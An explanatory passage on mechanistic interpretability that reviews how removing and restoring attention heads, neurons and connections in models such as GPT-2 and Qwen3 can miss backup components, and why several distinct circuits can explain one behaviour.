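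A model can also depend on a component that does nothing specific to the task. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected feed-forward neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This looks like good evidence that the 12 selected neurons help to recall capitals.

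But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so it could carry little information about any particular city. Like Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100, the neurons supplied a fixed signal that the rest of the model depended on. The experiment with random neurons could not show that the signal was fixed.

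### Removing parts and putting them back

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to explain which components a removal test will miss. They study circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. In an AND gate, a later component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share.

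Removing one component at a time from an intact network finds every input to an AND gate, because the gate needs all of them. It finds none of the inputs to an OR gate, because the remaining inputs keep the gate working. Starting with everything disabled and restoring one component at a time finds every input to an OR gate but none of the inputs to an AND gate, because one alone is not enough. Both tests find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

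Heads A and B behave almost like an OR gate. With both removed, the lead is 1. Restoring A alone raises it by 3, and restoring B alone raises it by 2.5, so the restoration test detects the backup that the removal test missed.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared removing attention heads with restoring them in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives something. They paired 1,000 ordinary sentences with corrupted versions that contained three unrelated names. To remove a head, they ran the model on the ordinary sentence but replaced that head's output with its output from the corrupted one. To restore a head, they ran the model on the corrupted sentence and replaced that head's output with its output from the ordinary one.

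Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the three main name movers. Restoring it raised the right name's lead by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did, but corrupting it lowered the lead by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Ranking heads by removal would have badly underestimated this head, as with head A.

Conversely, restoration can miss heads that removal identifies as important. One head that helps to detect the repeated name came second in the removal ranking, but restoring it added just 0.020. The corrupted sentence contained no repeated name, so the heads that normally use this head's output had nothing to process.

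A group of heads can help the model name the recipient while other heads are intact, but hinder it once those heads are corrupted. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the lead by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the lead by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was corrupted.

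The choice of corrupted sentence also affects how closely the two rankings agree. They agreed almost perfectly on a grammar task in which the sentences differed by one singular or plural word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the correlation was 0.15 on the naming task in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the tests give similar results when the corruption barely changes the model's activity.

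### Searching for backups

If researchers already know some of the important heads, they can remove those and see which others start to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a score:

growth = effect of removing a head after the known heads are gone − its effect in the intact model

In the example, B's growth is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, while an irrelevant head's is 0. The paper proves that no score based only on single components in the intact model can always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant head. The actual score uses the squared size of the change in the output, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a head can score highly whether removing it helps or harms the right answer.

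With the three name movers of GPT-2 small as the known heads, this score ranked a backup above another head 94.1% of the time. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 75.8%, because it mixed the backups with heads that had been important all along. The score's success rate fell to 40% in a control that removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any damage.

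Removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57, which confirms that their response had made up for some of the loss. This further drop was only about half the rise in their direct contribution, so other components may have adjusted in turn.

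Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the main circuit also made the published account of the circuit more complete. Incompleteness, measured by how differently the circuit and the full model respond when the name movers are removed, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. But removing the selected heads only roughly reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups. The resulting leads differed by 0.99, not much less than the 1.24 for random heads.

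The method needs a list of important heads to start from, so it can extend an existing explanation but can't produce one from scratch. The evidence for it from other mechanisms is also weaker. The score agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Some of the documented backups may not be backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that behave like name movers had practically the same effect on the answer whether or not the main name movers were present. Other backups did change when the main name movers were removed. One head's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

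### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also makes it hard to say which circuit a model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation.

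Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the naming task in GPT-2, then searched for another while penalising any connection the first had used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Each solved the task perfectly with all connections outside it set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 connections. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

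However, the two circuits do not seem to be independent backups. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit works perfectly alone, and removing the first takes away only the 96 connections they share. Either those shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes.

Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits, and they seem to form a shared core. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and just three gave 86.7%. Those three run from the input through the first feed-forward step to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output.

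This head is surprising because Vaidyanathan and colleagues list it among those that work against the right name in the intact model. The three connections give the head no information about where to attend. It may lower the score of every name each time it appears in the sentence, which would lower the repeated name, the wrong answer, twice. If so, the tiny circuit solves the task by a shortcut, and its success in isolation is poor evidence of how the intact model solves it.

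In the full model, cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Judging by single cuts alone, none of the connections would seem to matter, as with heads A and B. The reason is less clear here, because the three connections form a single chain and cutting any one of them should have broken it.

The search method alone can change which circuit is found. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests connections one by one and deletes those with little effect. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits contained 608 different connections in total, of which 174 appeared in every circuit.

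In the two-head example, suppose the algorithm deletes any head whose removal lowers performance by less than 1. It will delete whichever of A and B it tests first, and must then keep the other.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that such circuits can differ in their connections but work the same way. They extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance.

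To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly separated the two mechanisms. Their main result still applies only to connections between whole components, so the tests could have missed different features inside a component.

Both papers found many circuits around a small core that works well alone, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Part of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as one task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned the three core connections, they found no good circuit for the whole naming task, but they found good ones for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that circuits for one version of a task often fail on another.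 In all three models it tested, there were pairs of circuits for different versions of the naming task in which each circuit failed on the other's version.

### Whether functions have a location

There is a strong case against locating a function by removing a single component. Other components can compensate for the loss and hide what the removed one contributed, which Rushing and Nanda found in many models and is called self-repair. The size of any measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the component's output and on how the model was trained.

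A group of neurons that changes a model's answer may not be the only group that can. Yavuz asked three small models riddles, including one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Setting 12 neurons to the values they had on a simpler question, about the film's main character, usually changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. In one model, four of the neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* riddle.

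In some riddles, the full group of neurons reversed the model's preference between the two answers. Subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same in 3 of 10 of these riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was more common when the model had favored the right answer less strongly, perhaps because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between strong and weak preferences after seeing some of the results.

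A model that tolerates single removals may still rely on some components more than others for a given function. The heads that survived longest in the pruning experiments of Voita and colleagues had recognisable roles, and Shrestha and colleagues found single layers whose loss badly damaged one-digit arithmetic. An evenly spread function would have no such weak points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reports that circuits for different examples of a task share many components, and that removing these shared components does more harm than removing a random set of the same size.

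However, the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward steps, so removing those steps would probably damage many abilities at once. To show that a layer does arithmetic, an experimenter would therefore also have to show that the model can still do other things without it. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task, but they varied from example to example.

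On balance, the evidence supports locating some functions in groups of components, but a single removal does not prove where a function is carried out. A convincing study would measure the components' direct effects in the intact model, remove components together without retraining, replace their outputs with values from similar inputs, use a test hard enough to expose the loss, and include a control task to rule out general damage. Even then, the result would apply only to the versions of the task and the alternatives the experimenter had tried.

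Training can also make functions easier to locate. Self-ablating transformers, introduced in 2025, learn to select a limited number of neurons and attention units for each input and silence the rest, whereas structured dropout silences parts at random. In small models trained on simple stories, this made circuits more localised and neurons more specialised without making the models worse at predicting text. Removal experiments should be easier to interpret in such models, but they would not show where an ordinarily trained model carries out the same function.
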